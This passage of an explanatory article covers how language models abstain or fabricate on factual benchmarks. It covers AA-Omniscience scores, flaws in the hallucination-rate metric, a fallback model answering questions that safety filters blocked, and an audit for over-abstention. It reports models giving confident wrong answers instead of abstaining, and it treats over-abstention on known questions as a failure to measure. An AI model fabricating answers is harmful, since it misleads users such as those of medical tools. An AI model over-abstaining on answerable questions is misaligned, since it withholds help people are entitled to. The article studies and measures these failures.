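Adding the option to ordinary multiple-choice tests had little effect, even on a logic test where GPT-5.4-nano was right only half the time. The effect may be specific to true-or-false logic, where "unknown" is a standard third answer. Both of the affected datasets normally include problems labelled "unknown", which the researchers had left out. Still, the experiment shows that adding an "I don't know" option to test abstention can change the behaviour being measured.

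### How current models do

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs the most useful public test of this kind. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. Models answer from memory. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the penalty for a wrong answer is 1. When the test launched in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero.

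Version 1.1, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions and drops those that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores. The table shows the most accurate model on three dates. The wrong-answer columns are calculated from accuracy and net score.

| Results page | Most accurate model | Right | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | Net score | Best net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
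| Earlier in 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 86% | 20 | 33 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) |
| Later in 2026, before version 1.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 73% | 43 | 44 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Version 1.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 57% | 67 | 67 (the same model) |

On the first two dates, the most accurate model did not have the best net score. Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5.5 first on accuracy but third on net score, and later ranked Fable 5.1 first on accuracy but just behind GPT-6 Astra on net score. Fable 5.2 now leads on both measures in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an improvement in a year. More reasoning effort raised Fable 5.2's accuracy from 77% to 79% without adding wrong answers, unlike the older reasoning models in AbstentionBench, though AbstentionBench used a different kind of question.

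When Fable 5.2 doesn't give the right answer, it still gives a wrong one more than half the time. At a penalty of 9, its score would be about −29, well below that of a model that always abstained.

Artificial Analysis calls the share in the fifth column the hallucination rate. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest, at 4%, so it almost never fabricates an answer when it doesn't have one. It must also get fewer questions right, at most about 65%, because a higher share would put it in the top three on net score. It could be the better choice of the two for a medical reference tool.

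The hallucination rate means little by itself, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. The third-lowest rate on the current page belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, and before version 1.1 another tiny model had the lowest rate, at 1%.

The hallucination rate can also get worse when a model improves. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy makes up 10% of the company's overall index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up 5%. Suppose Fable 5.2 learned the answers to some of the questions on which it now abstains, equal to 1% of all questions. Higher accuracy would add 0.10 points to its index. But its wrong answers would be 12 out of 20 failures instead of 12 out of 21, and the higher hallucination rate would subtract 0.14 points. The model would score slightly lower despite answering more questions correctly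 and fabricating no more often, a problem the net score doesn't have.

Memorised questions don't seem to explain the results, because net scores on the published and secret questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points across 86 models.

Safety refusals are harder to separate. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Anthropic's filters stopped some test questions from reaching Claude Fable 5. Evaluators could count these questions as failures or send them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The entry for Fable 5.2 is labeled "Default Fallback", so another model may have produced some of the answers behind its 79%.

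Newer models don't always abstain more often. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions answered from memory. It gives more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score, which subtracts one point for each wrong answer, is slightly lower. With a higher penalty, the older model would be clearly ahead.

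### A short audit

A developer who has trained a model to abstain can check it with four sets of questions, none of which appeared in training.

1. **Known questions.** Sample the original model ten times on each question and keep about 500 that it nearly always gets right. The share on which the new model abstains is its over-abstention. With 500 questions, a true rate of 5% will usually show up as something between 3% and 7%. Add some questions that the original gets right about half the time, to see where the new model switches from answering to abstaining.
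2. **Unanswerable questions, each with an answerable twin.** For example, include birthdays that nobody has published alongside ones the model knows.
3. **New domains.** Choose subjects that the preference data didn't cover and report each one separately. Then tell the model to guess wherever it abstained, and compare these guesses with its voluntary answers.
4. **Reworded prompts.** Ask the same questions in several phrasings, with and without an "Unknown" option, and count how often the model changes between answering and abstaining. Then state penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. Abstention should rise with the penalty but barely move with the phrasing.

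The developer should run the original model on all four sets as well. The developer should also choose the penalty for the main score before seeing any results. For each set, the report should give the numbers of right answers, wrong answers, abstentions and safety refusals. A person should regrade a sample that includes all four kinds of response.
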